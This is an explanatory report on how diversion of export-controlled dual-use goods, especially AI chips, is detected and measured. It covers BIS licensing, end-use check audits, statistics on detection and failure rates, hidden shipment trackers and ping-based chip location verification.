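# How Diverted Controlled Technology Is Detected, and How Often

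## What is diversion, and what does it mean to detect it?

Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. A machine tool that grinds parts for car engines can also grind parts for missiles, and the processors that train a commercial chatbot can also run weapons simulations. Governments let companies trade in such goods but require a license for some sales, depending on the item, its destination and who will use it. Diversion is the movement of a controlled good to a user, place or use that export rules forbid.

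In the United States, the main rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers. An exporter looks up its product on a control list, checks whether that entry needs a license for the destination country, and screens the buyer against lists of restricted parties. The most important of these is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that need a license even for goods that others in the same country can buy without one. If the exporter needs a license, it applies to BIS and names the buyer, any intermediaries and the final user. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy help review the application. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, in 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025.

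Most exports never pass through this process, because most goods need no license for most destinations. A diverter can therefore avoid official review before a sale by stating in the paperwork that the item is going to a country where it needs no license.

### How goods go astray

The simplest method is to lie about the end user. Cadence Design Systems, a US maker of chip-design software, sold to Central South CAD Center. BIS described this customer as an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, and alleged that Cadence had reason to know. Cadence pleaded guilty and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

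A front company is a buyer that exists mainly to make the purchase, often with an owner on paper who has no visible tie to the real customer. Front companies work well with transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. Transshipment is legal in itself, and ports such as Singapore and Hong Kong handle so much of it that a container changing ships there attracts no special notice. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia.

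Resale after delivery is probably the hardest route to detect, because the buyer is real, the goods arrive, and every document may have been true when it was signed. US rules still apply to the item after delivery. A later shipment from one foreign country to another (a reexport) or a handover within the same country (an in-country transfer) can need its own license, and doing either without a required license is also diversion.

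### The rules on AI chips since 2022

Whether a particular AI chip in China counts as diverted depends partly on the date, because the US rules have changed almost every year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. Nvidia then designed slower versions that fell just under the limits, and a year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) redrew the limits to catch them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a worldwide licensing scheme, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had built to fit the earlier limits, then reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban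 on China*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that China could buy the much stronger Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a site for law firms' client notes. The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. It extends the controls to remote use of chips in foreign data centers and, because of diversion risks, adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

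For direct sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has set the line since 15 January 2026. The November rule appears to leave it in place, since Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes does not include it. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 (operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation) and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, the MI325X and weaker chips qualify. Faster chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, face a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS refuses by default. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that its shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and an independent American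 laboratory must confirm the chips' performance.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A presumption of denial still applies if a Malaysian reseller sends an H200 on to Shenzhen, or if a licensed Chinese buyer passes one to another Chinese firm.

Even so, the legal trade could have been very large. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The committee also said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts as go-betweens. If that is true, even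 licensed chips could be diverted.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached their buyers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Beijing had restricted imports and that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reports that Nvidia had left such sales out of its forecast. At the start of December 2026, a Chinese company may lawfully buy an H200 if BIS grants a license, but Nvidia has no plans to ship one.

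Until late 2025, an H200 in a Chinese data center was good evidence that someone had violated export controls. Now an investigator also has to show that the chip was not exported under a license.

### Who looks, and where cases drop out

BIS has its own criminal investigators and stations export control officers at US embassies and consulates. These officers carried out about 88 percent of its 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025. An end-use check is an official visit to a foreign buyer, either before export (a pre-license check) or after it (a post-shipment verification). Within the Department of Homeland Security, Homeland Security Investigations pursues smuggling of all kinds, and Customs and Border Protection can hold cargo at the port. The FBI typically gets involved when it suspects that a foreign government is behind the purchase. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute,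 through its National Security Division and the regional US attorneys. BIS can act alone only in civil cases, by imposing fines and issuing orders that bar a company from dealing in US goods.

Other countries divide licensing and enforcement differently. In Germany, a federal office called BAFA issues the licenses and the customs service investigates. Britain's tax and customs authority, HMRC, enforces its export rules, and Singapore Customs handles both permits and enforcement. US agents cannot make arrests in any of these countries, so they depend on the host government's help. A resale that breaks US rules may not break local law.

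Somebody has to detect a violation, an agency has to investigate it, and prosecutors have to bring a charge before a court can convict. Cases drop out at every step, including in court.

Violations that nobody notices are the first to drop out of the count, and the hardest to see, because no one opens a file on them. Others may be reported but not pursued, because the tip contains too little information or there are too few agents. BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026, and its fiscal 2027 request would more than double the size of its enforcement team, Miller & Chevalier note. An investigation can also end with a warning letter, which carries no penalty. BIS sent 455 of these letters in fiscal 2025.

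Many violations that BIS pursues never become criminal cases, because a criminal charge requires proof that the exporter acted willfully. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, moved assembly and testing work to South Korea and shipped from there to a customer on the Entity List. BIS stated that the company's compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test, and the company paid about $252 million in a civil settlement. Bosch, the German engineering group, disclosed its own violations involving the Chinese company Huawei and paid about $36 million, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. Both cases fit the definition of diversion, but a count of criminal charges would omit them.

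Charges do not always end in convictions either. Some defendants live abroad and never appear in a US court, and others plead guilty to a different offense or are acquitted.

BIS counted 162 indictments in calendar 2025, up from 112 the year before, and 65 convictions of people and companies in fiscal 2025. Many of those convictions stem from charges brought in earlier years, so dividing 65 by 162 does not give a conviction rate. The rise in indictments could reflect more diversion or more agents looking for it.

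The totals also do not isolate dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security list of convictions for fiscal 2025 includes a man who filed false export papers for stolen vehicles and several people who sent guns to Mexico. But a search limited to export-control offenses can miss relevant cases. One defendant on the list received 33 months in prison for money laundering conspiracy over a jig grinder, a high-precision machine tool, that was bound for Russia.

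### Detection is not interdiction

Interdiction means stopping a diverted shipment before it arrives. Detection means only that authorities or reporters learn of the diversion, whether before or after the shipment arrives. A journalist who finds banned servers on sale in a Shenzhen market has detected the diversion but not interdicted it. A customs officer may also interdict a shipment without detecting the diversion, by holding a crate over a faulty form and never learning that its real destination was forbidden.

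BIS recorded 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025. A detention is a temporary hold while officials check whether a shipment may leave, and some detained shipments turn out to be lawful. Seizures are closer to interdictions, but the count covers everything BIS controls, including firearms.

The distinction matters most for goods that keep their value to the buyer. If officials learn two years late that a military laboratory received a batch of AI chips, they may punish the seller and close the route, but the laboratory will already have had two years to use the chips.

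### Four measures

The base rate of diversion is the share of all exports of a good that is diverted. The detection rate is the share of diverted goods that authorities or reporters ever learn of. The charged share is the share of diverted goods that prosecutors name in criminal charges. Detection lag is the time between the first diverted shipment and when officials first learn of it.

An invented example shows how much these rates can differ. Suppose companies export 1,000 shipments of a controlled chip in a year. Diverters send 50 of them to forbidden buyers, authorities discover 10 of those 50, and prosecutors bring charges over 2. The base rate is 5 percent (50 out of 1,000), the detection rate is 20 percent (10 out of 50), and the charged share is 4 percent (2 out of 50). A newspaper could correctly report that authorities found violations in 1 percent of shipments (10 out of 1,000),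 and a reader could easily mistake that figure for the base rate, which is five times higher.

These percentages count every shipment equally, regardless of size. Suppose the 1,000 shipments carry 50,000 chips in total. Of the 50 diverted shipments, 40 carry 25 chips each and 10 carry 400 each, which makes 5,000 diverted chips. If we count chips instead of shipments, the answers depend on which shipments the authorities found.

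| Measure | By shipment | By chips, if authorities find 9 small and 1 large, and prosecutors charge 2 small | By chips, if authorities find 5 small and 5 large, and prosecutors charge 2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of diversion | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 20% | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| Charged share | 4% | 1% | 16% |

Ten discoveries and two charges can therefore mean that authorities know of an eighth of the diverted chips or more than two fifths of them. Which is more realistic is unclear, because large operations involve more people and money and so leave more traces, but they can also pay for better cover. Counting legal cases makes the rate harder still to interpret, since one indictment can cover many shipments. The Super Micro charges, for example, count as one case but involve $2.5 billion of servers. Volume is usually the better basis for a good whose danger grows with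 quantity, and "detection rate" here means the rate by volume unless stated otherwise. The natural measure of volume for AI chips is computing capacity, often counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

Lag affects the other measures because officials keep discovering past diversions. If the 50 diverted shipments all left in 2024 and officials first heard of one in March 2026, the detection rate calculated at the end of 2025 would be zero. Rates for recent years therefore tend to look lower than they will eventually be. Lag is also hard for outsiders to measure. An indictment gives the date of the charge, but the date an agent first heard of the scheme often isn't made public, so measuring to the date of the charge overstates the lag.

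In practice, nobody knows the number of diverted shipments, which the example gave as 50. Trade statistics may give the 1,000, and enforcement records may give the 10 and the 2, but the number diverted has to come from other evidence. The same ten discoveries would fit 20 diverted shipments and a detection rate of 50 percent, or 500 diverted shipments and a rate of 2 percent.

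## What do end-use checks find, and what do they miss?

The most direct way to learn whether a buyer still has the goods is to visit and check. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 were pre-license checks, which can stop a sale before anything ships. BIS receives about 30,500 license applications a year, so it completed fewer than two pre-license checks per thousand applications. The other 1,786 checks were post-shipment verifications, so any diverted goods had already left the United States before BIS checked.

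### How a check works

*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, divides an end-use check into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting.

In the targeting step, a BIS specialist chooses a shipment to check by searching shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers or destinations. The specialist can also choose exports that needed no license. BIS refuses licenses for high-risk goods bound for Russia and Belarus, so specialists working on those countries mostly look for goods that a buyer elsewhere might send on there.

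The specialist then tells the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming, and the officer who will make the visit arranges it through the US embassy.

The inspecting officer goes to the shipment's intended destination, checks that the goods are there and being used as stated, and collects evidence such as photographs. Although BIS does not require it, specialists try to get the license, invoice, shipping papers and product pictures from the exporter beforehand so that the officer knows what to look for.

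The officer then recommends one of three ratings. A favorable rating means the buyer is following the rules. An unfavorable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as missing goods or an unauthorized use. An unverified rating means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or had no office at its stated address. The specialist enters the result in BIS's case management system, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

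When a check fails, the specialist is supposed to put the company on an internal watch list, which BIS uses to screen later license applications. An unfavorable rating should also produce an investigative lead, the preliminary file from which BIS may open a case. After an unverified rating, the specialist can nominate the company for the Unverified List, which brings tighter restrictions on its purchases.

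### Why consent and notice matter

BIS agents have full law enforcement powers in the United States, but its export control officers abroad serve at embassies as commercial officers. Their visits count as compliance work, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a study of firearms exports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. An officer therefore can't force a company to open its warehouse. If the host government withholds permission or the company refuses entry, the officer can only record the check as unverified.

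Each country also has its own rules for these visits, and BIS officials told GAO that some are complex. A government that dislikes US export controls could use such rules to limit the number of checks without banning them. BIS cited its officers' access when it rejected an OIG recommendation to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check.

Advance notice gives an honest company time to find its records and gather the right people, but it also gives a dishonest one time to borrow the goods back or substitute something similar, like the dummy servers that inspectors saw in one AI chip case. How well such deception works probably depends on the product. A large machine tool is hard to fake or to move for a day, but the valuable part of a server is inside a metal case that looks much like any other. The officer also has to know how many units the buyer received to tell whether any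 are missing. The inventory gap at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, raises the same problem on a larger scale.

The timing of a visit also affects what it finds. Once a check is requested, BIS guidance allows 14 days for a pre-license check and 60 days for a post-shipment verification. An officer who arrives soon after delivery may see goods that the buyer plans to resell the next month, and will rate the check favorable. An officer who arrives years later is more likely to find the goods gone but less likely to trace them. BIS has not settled on how old a shipment should be when it is checked. One specialist told the Commerce Department OIG that they looked for shipments about 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years.

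### Eleven officers

BIS had 11 export control officer posts overseas on 1 October 2024, the first day of fiscal 2025. Their share of that year's checks averaged roughly 147 per post, or about three a week. The officers also train foreign companies and work with host governments on export rules.

GAO found that most of Africa and the Western Hemisphere had no such officer. BIS covers the gaps with pairs of agents who fly from the United States for about two weeks at a time, mostly between May and September. They have to arrange their visits weeks ahead, so they rarely make pre-license checks, and they usually don't know the local market.

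When no agent is available, BIS asks diplomats to do the check. Trade-promotion officers from another Commerce agency carried out 14 firearms checks between fiscal 2021 and 2023. In 11 of them, an officer involved was also responsible for recruiting foreign buyers for an American gun trade show. In two cases, the officer signed up the company being checked as a delegate to the show. The 14 made up only about 5 percent of the firearms checks, but most were pre-license checks, where a favorable rating lets the shipment go ahead.

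GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a separate study of BIS's staffing published four months later, counted 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, including 247 in enforcement. About 9 percent of all positions were vacant. Enforcement staffing had grown by 44 percent since 2013, and end-use checks rose by a similar proportion, from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023. Congress has since funded additional export control officers. Remote location checks could also replace some visits if they prove reliable.

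### China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years. American companies made 9.35 million exports there in the same period.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | Exports per verification (rounded) |
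|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

The auditors described this coverage as less than 1 percent, but over the full five years it was less than 0.01 percent. Verifications nearly quadrupled between fiscal 2022 and 2023, while exports fell slightly. Such a large increase in one year is probably due more to access, staffing or priorities than to any change in the amount of diversion.

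These figures understate the share of controlled exports that BIS checks, because the totals include every kind of export, and most US exports fall outside BIS's jurisdiction or pose little risk. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit for this reason and gave farm products as an example. Neither audit counts controlled goods separately, so the true coverage is unknown. If one export in a hundred to China and Hong Kong were a controlled item, and BIS checked nothing else, the 174 verifications in fiscal 2024 would have covered about 1 percent of controlled exports, a hundred times the audit's figure for all exports.

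BIS did not always check the shipments it selected. When the auditors looked, 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in BIS's system, and nobody had made the visit for 23 of those. This lapse is more serious than the low coverage of exports in general, because BIS had already judged these shipments worth checking. The 23 shipments were worth $1.75 million in total, far less than the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, but a cheap component can still be important to a weapons program.

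The other 76 checks had passed BIS's deadlines for closing them, which give a specialist ten days to submit a favorable result and five to submit a failed one. Half had been open for more than a year. Officers had made most of these visits, but the results had not been passed on. Specialists had therefore not opened investigative leads for five of the checks, and in 13 they had not put companies with failed ratings on the watch list. An officer could see signs of diversion at a buyer in Shenzhen, and colleagues could review that buyer's next license application without knowing about them.

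BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. Their case management system sends no reminders, so supervisors have to open records one by one to find overdue checks. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations but disputed the finding that it had not done enough to enforce the controls, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its work. That is fair, since its agents also follow tips and search records. But the OIG replied that these checks are BIS's main way to verify that exported goods have not been diverted.

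### Russia and Belarus

The Russia audit reports both the number of end-use checks and their results. BIS made 2,988 checks worldwide in fiscal 2022 and 2023, of which 676 related mainly to Russia or Belarus.

| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

Officers found signs of a violation in 38 of the 676 checks (5.6 percent) and couldn't complete another 94. BIS counted both groups as failures in its reply, and argued that a failure rate of almost 20 percent (132 of 676) showed that the checks worked. Some of the companies in the incomplete checks may have been fronts that had already closed, and an empty office at the address on the invoice is a strong hint of that. Others may have moved or declined to let an American official in.

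It is also hard to judge BIS's skill in choosing targets from a 20 percent failure rate, because BIS does not know how many checks would have failed if it had picked the shipments at random. Its selection was haphazard. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists responsible and found that most did not know about or use the annual strategy document that sets BIS's priorities. None had carried out a risk assessment, and they kept no record of why they had chosen one shipment over another. They searched millions of shipping records by hand with filters and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official likened to "finding a needle in a haystack."

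The OIG had reported similar problems in 2020. BIS responded by writing guides, but these explained how to enter data, not how to pick a target.

The records of the visits were also often incomplete. The auditors examined 157 of the checks, including every failed one. For 111 of them, the case management system lacked shipping records or evidence from the site. Specialists later produced extra documents for 79 of these, but for seven checks they could find no documents, not even the officer's trip report. Supervisors often decided the final rating without seeing photographs or invoices. This weakens the favorable ratings in particular, because nobody could later test them against the evidence.

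Follow-up was also patchy. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 never resulted in an entry on the watch list. Specialists made some of the other entries nearly two years late, and 19 only after the auditors asked. In one case, an officer reported that a company had not answered BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. A front company in that position could keep buying under the same name.

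BIS also opened 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus in this period and had closed only seven by the time of the audit. Cases usually take four to five years to investigate and close. A low share charged in recent years may therefore mean that the cases are unfinished rather than that BIS missed the diversion.

### The State Department's checks on arms

The State Department licenses exports of most military equipment and runs its own end-use checks through a program called Blue Lantern. The Arms Export Control Act requires the program, according to the department's *Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles*. Officials check buyers before a license is issued, between licensing and shipment, and after delivery.

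State's Blue Lantern checks come back unfavorable more often than BIS checks do. In fiscal 2024, 123 of the 341 cases that State closed were unfavorable, or 36 percent, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, a summary of the department's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm put the rate at above 40 percent for fiscal 2019 (*Defense Export End Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*), just under a third for fiscal 2021 (*Defense Export Checks Find More Problems*), and 27 percent of more than 350 cases for fiscal 2025.

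Unfavorable end-use checks include problems other than diversion, so they don't show that foreign buyers divert a third of American arms. The State Department's Office of Inspector General has defined an unfavorable result broadly enough to include incomplete or inaccurate information on a license application. The Federation of American Scientists described a range from minor infractions to gray-market transfers to embargoed regimes. In fiscal 2024, the most common cause of an unfavorable result was a refusal to cooperate, with 32 cases. Another 11 cases involved poor storage, and only four involved unauthorized reexports or retransfers.

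In fiscal 2022, State rated 67 of 226 checks unfavorable but documented no instance of diversion, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report*. It separately counted three unauthorized reexports or retransfers, which are diversion in the sense used here because the goods went to someone the license did not cover. Those three proven diversions amount to 1.3 percent of checks, almost the same rate as the four in fiscal 2024. The real number among the checked shipments may well be higher, because a buyer that has passed the goods on has a strong reason to refuse a visit.

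State has no separate rating for checks that it can't complete, so its unfavorable rate corresponds to BIS's unfavorable and unverified ratings combined.

| Program | Fiscal years | Checks | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, related to Russia and Belarus | 2022–2023 | 676 | 20% |
| BIS, firearms | 2021–2023 | 310 | 8% |
| State, firearms | 2017–2019 | 376 | 27% |
| State, all arms | 2022 | 226 | 30% |
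| State, all arms | 2024 | 341 | 36% |
| State, all arms | 2025 | more than 350 | 27% |

GAO's firearms figures are the closest thing to a comparison of State and BIS on the same kind of product. The failure rate was more than three times as high at State as at BIS. The two agencies mostly checked at different stages, so BIS's lower rate does not necessarily mean that gun buyers became more honest when it took over most of these licenses in 2020. Most of State's checks included a visit before the license was issued, when an official can fail an application because the details don't match, while most of BIS's checks took place after delivery. The figures also cover different years, and GAO warned that differences in the two agencies' licensing rules could make comparisons of their license data misleading.

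Rates for single regions are even less reliable. State's unfavorable rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 percent in fiscal 2024 to 50 percent in fiscal 2025, while the rate for sub-Saharan Africa fell from 40 percent to 10 percent. Each region accounted for only a small part of the program, so a few cases can change its rate substantially.

### Why the failure rate is not the base rate

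State and BIS both target end-use checks at transactions that look suspicious. State uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications for possible checks, and its staff reviewed 173,514 name matches in fiscal 2025. Because the checks focus on suspicious shipments, their failure rate doesn't measure how often diversion occurs among all shipments.

A short formula shows how far apart the two can be. Let f be the base rate. Let k be how many times likelier a checked shipment is to be diverted than an average one, so that k = 10 means the specialists' choices are ten times as risky as random ones. Let s be the share of diverted shipments that an officer recognizes on a visit. If officers raise no false alarms, the share of checks that uncover diversion is

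h = s × k × f

and so f = h / (s × k). The Russia audit gives 5.6 percent for h, if every unfavorable rating was a real diversion. Suppose that officers recognize half of the diverted shipments they visit. The base rate is then about 11 percent if targeting is no better than chance (k = 1), 1.1 percent if k is 10, and 0.11 percent if k is 100. The same 38 unfavorable checks fit all three.

The failure rate may not even be an upper limit, because k can be less than 1, which would mean that targeted shipments are better than average. Specialists look for known names and odd paperwork, which a professional smuggler takes care to avoid. If the checks mainly catch careless buyers, the shipments that nobody visits could be worse. The value of s is just as uncertain, because when a smuggler fools the officer, the check is recorded as favorable.

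### What random checks could and could not do

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) picked shipments at random, each would have the same chance of being checked, and the share of diverted shipments among those checked would approach the share among all exports as the number of checks grew.

Suppose that smugglers divert a share f of all shipments and that an officer always recognizes diversion. One random check then has a probability of f of hitting a diverted shipment and 1 − f of missing. Two checks in a row both miss with probability (1 − f) × (1 − f), and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that at least one of them hits is whatever remains:

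1 − (1 − f)^n

This treats each pick as independent of the last, which is accurate enough when n is tiny compared with the number of exports.

If 1 percent of shipments are diverted, the chance that all 174 verifications from fiscal 2024 find no diversion is 0.99^174, or about 17 percent. The chance that at least one finds diversion is therefore about 83 percent, and with 299 checks it would exceed 95 percent. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, 174 checks have only a 16 percent chance of finding any diversion. If officers recognize only half of the diverted shipments they visit, f becomes s × f in the formula, with s = 0.5, and the chance for 174 checks at a 1 percent base rate falls from 83 percent to 58 percent.

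Random checks would therefore be a good way to measure diversion. If BIS made 174 random checks, inspected perfectly and found no diversion, it could say with 95 percent confidence that smugglers divert less than about 1.7 percent of shipments. It could also learn whether its targeting works by comparing the results with those of its targeted checks. A sensible sample would cover only controlled goods, and would give large shipments more weight if the aim were to measure the volume of diverted goods.

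Random checks would be a poor way to catch diversion. If 1 percent of shipments were diverted, the 1,786,369 exports of fiscal 2024 would include about 17,900 diverted shipments. On average, 174 random checks would reach 1.74 of them, or about 0.01 percent. That share would be the same at any diversion rate, because random checks reach the same fraction of diverted shipments as of all shipments. Finding one diverted shipment could expose more if investigators then examined the buyer's other purchases, but the audits suggest that BIS does not always do so.

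Better targeting proportionally increases the number of diverted shipments that checks reach. If specialists could choose shipments ten times as likely to be diverted as the average, the same 174 visits would reach about 17 diverted shipments, or 0.1 percent of all those diverted. To reach a tenth of them with random checks, BIS would need about 179,000 checks a year in China and Hong Kong alone, 97 times the number it made worldwide in fiscal 2025.

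## What can trackers and location checks detect?

An end-use check shows where goods are on the day an officer visits. To follow goods for longer, investigators can hide a tracker in a shipment they already suspect, as US agencies have done for decades. The government could also require location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Such a check could cover every chip a company exports, including those nobody suspects, but no US law requires one yet.

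### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. The story, carried by Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said that agents track only selected shipments under investigation. Five others, who work in the AI server trade, knew of trackers in shipments from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro that contained Nvidia and AMD chips.

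The trackers were usually in the packaging. Two people in the server trade described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and in the servers themselves. Another had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone. BIS is typically involved in the tracking, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI sometimes take part.

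Reuters could not determine how often agents use trackers in chip cases, or when they started. Its sources in the server trade did not know who installs the devices or where along the route. Dell said it was not aware of any such government program, Super Micro declined to comment on one, Nvidia said it does not put secret trackers in its products, and AMD did not answer. All of the sources were anonymous, but there were several and their accounts were consistent, so the practice is probably real, though it is unknown what it has caught.

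A tracker is most useful when an agent suspects diversion but lacks proof. Suppose a reseller in Malaysia orders far more servers than its small data center could hold. The export papers may be accurate, but they only cover the trip to Malaysia. A tracker can show that the boxes left for China a week later, which route they took, and which warehouse they stopped at. Prosecutors can use that evidence in court, although they still need messages or witnesses to show that the seller acted willfully. Agents can also follow the shipment as it moves, so they may be able to have it intercepted if a friendly customs service can reach it in time.

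Trackers provide no information about shipments that nobody suspected. If agents tracked 20 suspect shipments and 15 went to China, the result would show that the agents choose their suspects well, but it would not give the base rate of diversion. The failure rate of targeted end-use checks does not give that rate either.

Trackers are also limited by time. They need power and a signal, and a tracker in the packaging stays behind when the buyer unpacks the servers. Trackers are therefore much better at detecting diversion during the weeks in transit than a resale a year after delivery.

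### How a ping-based check works

A location check that uses the chip itself could continue for as long as the chip is in use. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared several such checks and found those based on signal delay the most promising. They are less precise than GPS but much harder to fool.

The regulator, or a company it trusts, sets up servers called landmarks at known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number over the internet and starts a clock. The chip combines the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result, which the landmark uses to confirm which chip replied. The reply must also be fresh, because nobody could have prepared an answer to a random number in advance. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and converts the delay into a maximum distance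 to the chip.

The conversion depends on the speed of light. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km between the landmark and the chip. If t is the round trip in milliseconds and d is the distance in kilometers, then

d ≤ 100 × t

The chip also needs time to compute its answer, and cables rarely run straight, so the true distance is shorter than the formula's maximum. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light through fiber, so a cautious regulator might allow 150 km per millisecond.

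Suppose a company declares that its servers are in Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city about 20 km from a landmark in Singapore. One of the servers' chips replies to the landmark after 3 milliseconds, so it is within 300 km, or 450 km on the cautious assumption. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fiber, so this chip is not in Shenzhen.

| Round trip to Singapore | Maximum distance over fiber | Could the chip be in Johor Bahru? | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
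|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | Yes | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Yes | No |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | Yes | No |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the same chip starts taking 40 milliseconds to reply. It may have moved to Shenzhen, or it may still be in Johor Bahru behind a slow connection. A fast reply proves that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one can result from either distance or network delay. Repeating the measurement helps, because congestion varies and the fastest reply gives the closest estimate of the true distance. Using more landmarks also helps. For example, a 2-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hong Kong would put the chip within 200 km of that city, ruling out Johor Bahru.

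Delay is hard to fake because a smuggler can slow a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. This guarantee holds only if the secret key stays inside the chip, since the landmark would accept a reply from anyone who has the key. The check therefore depends as much on the security of the hardware and software as on the physics.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula, 20 miles (32 km) corresponds to about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish data centers in the same city.

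### How CSET compared the methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, pings, and estimates based on the networks that a chip connects to. The researchers judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise described the comparison in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

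Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the other methods fell short on security, a serious defect in a tool meant to catch smugglers, and some were also weak on verifiability or accuracy. A company's inventory software, for example, may help an honest owner find its servers but be useless when the owner wants to hide them.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not detect more per dollar than pings in any scenario. According to CSET, pings also scale better as the number of chips abroad grows. This is likely because one landmark can check many chips, while every inspection needs a person on site.

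Such a lopsided result probably does not depend on a single guess about prices or smuggling rates. It could still be wrong if every scenario shared a mistaken assumption, for instance about how well chips resist tampering. A method can also detect more chips per dollar than the alternatives and still miss most diverted chips.

CSET concluded that the United States could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it found significant shortcomings that limit the checks' value, and thought these had received too little attention in the debate. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra costs might deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many.

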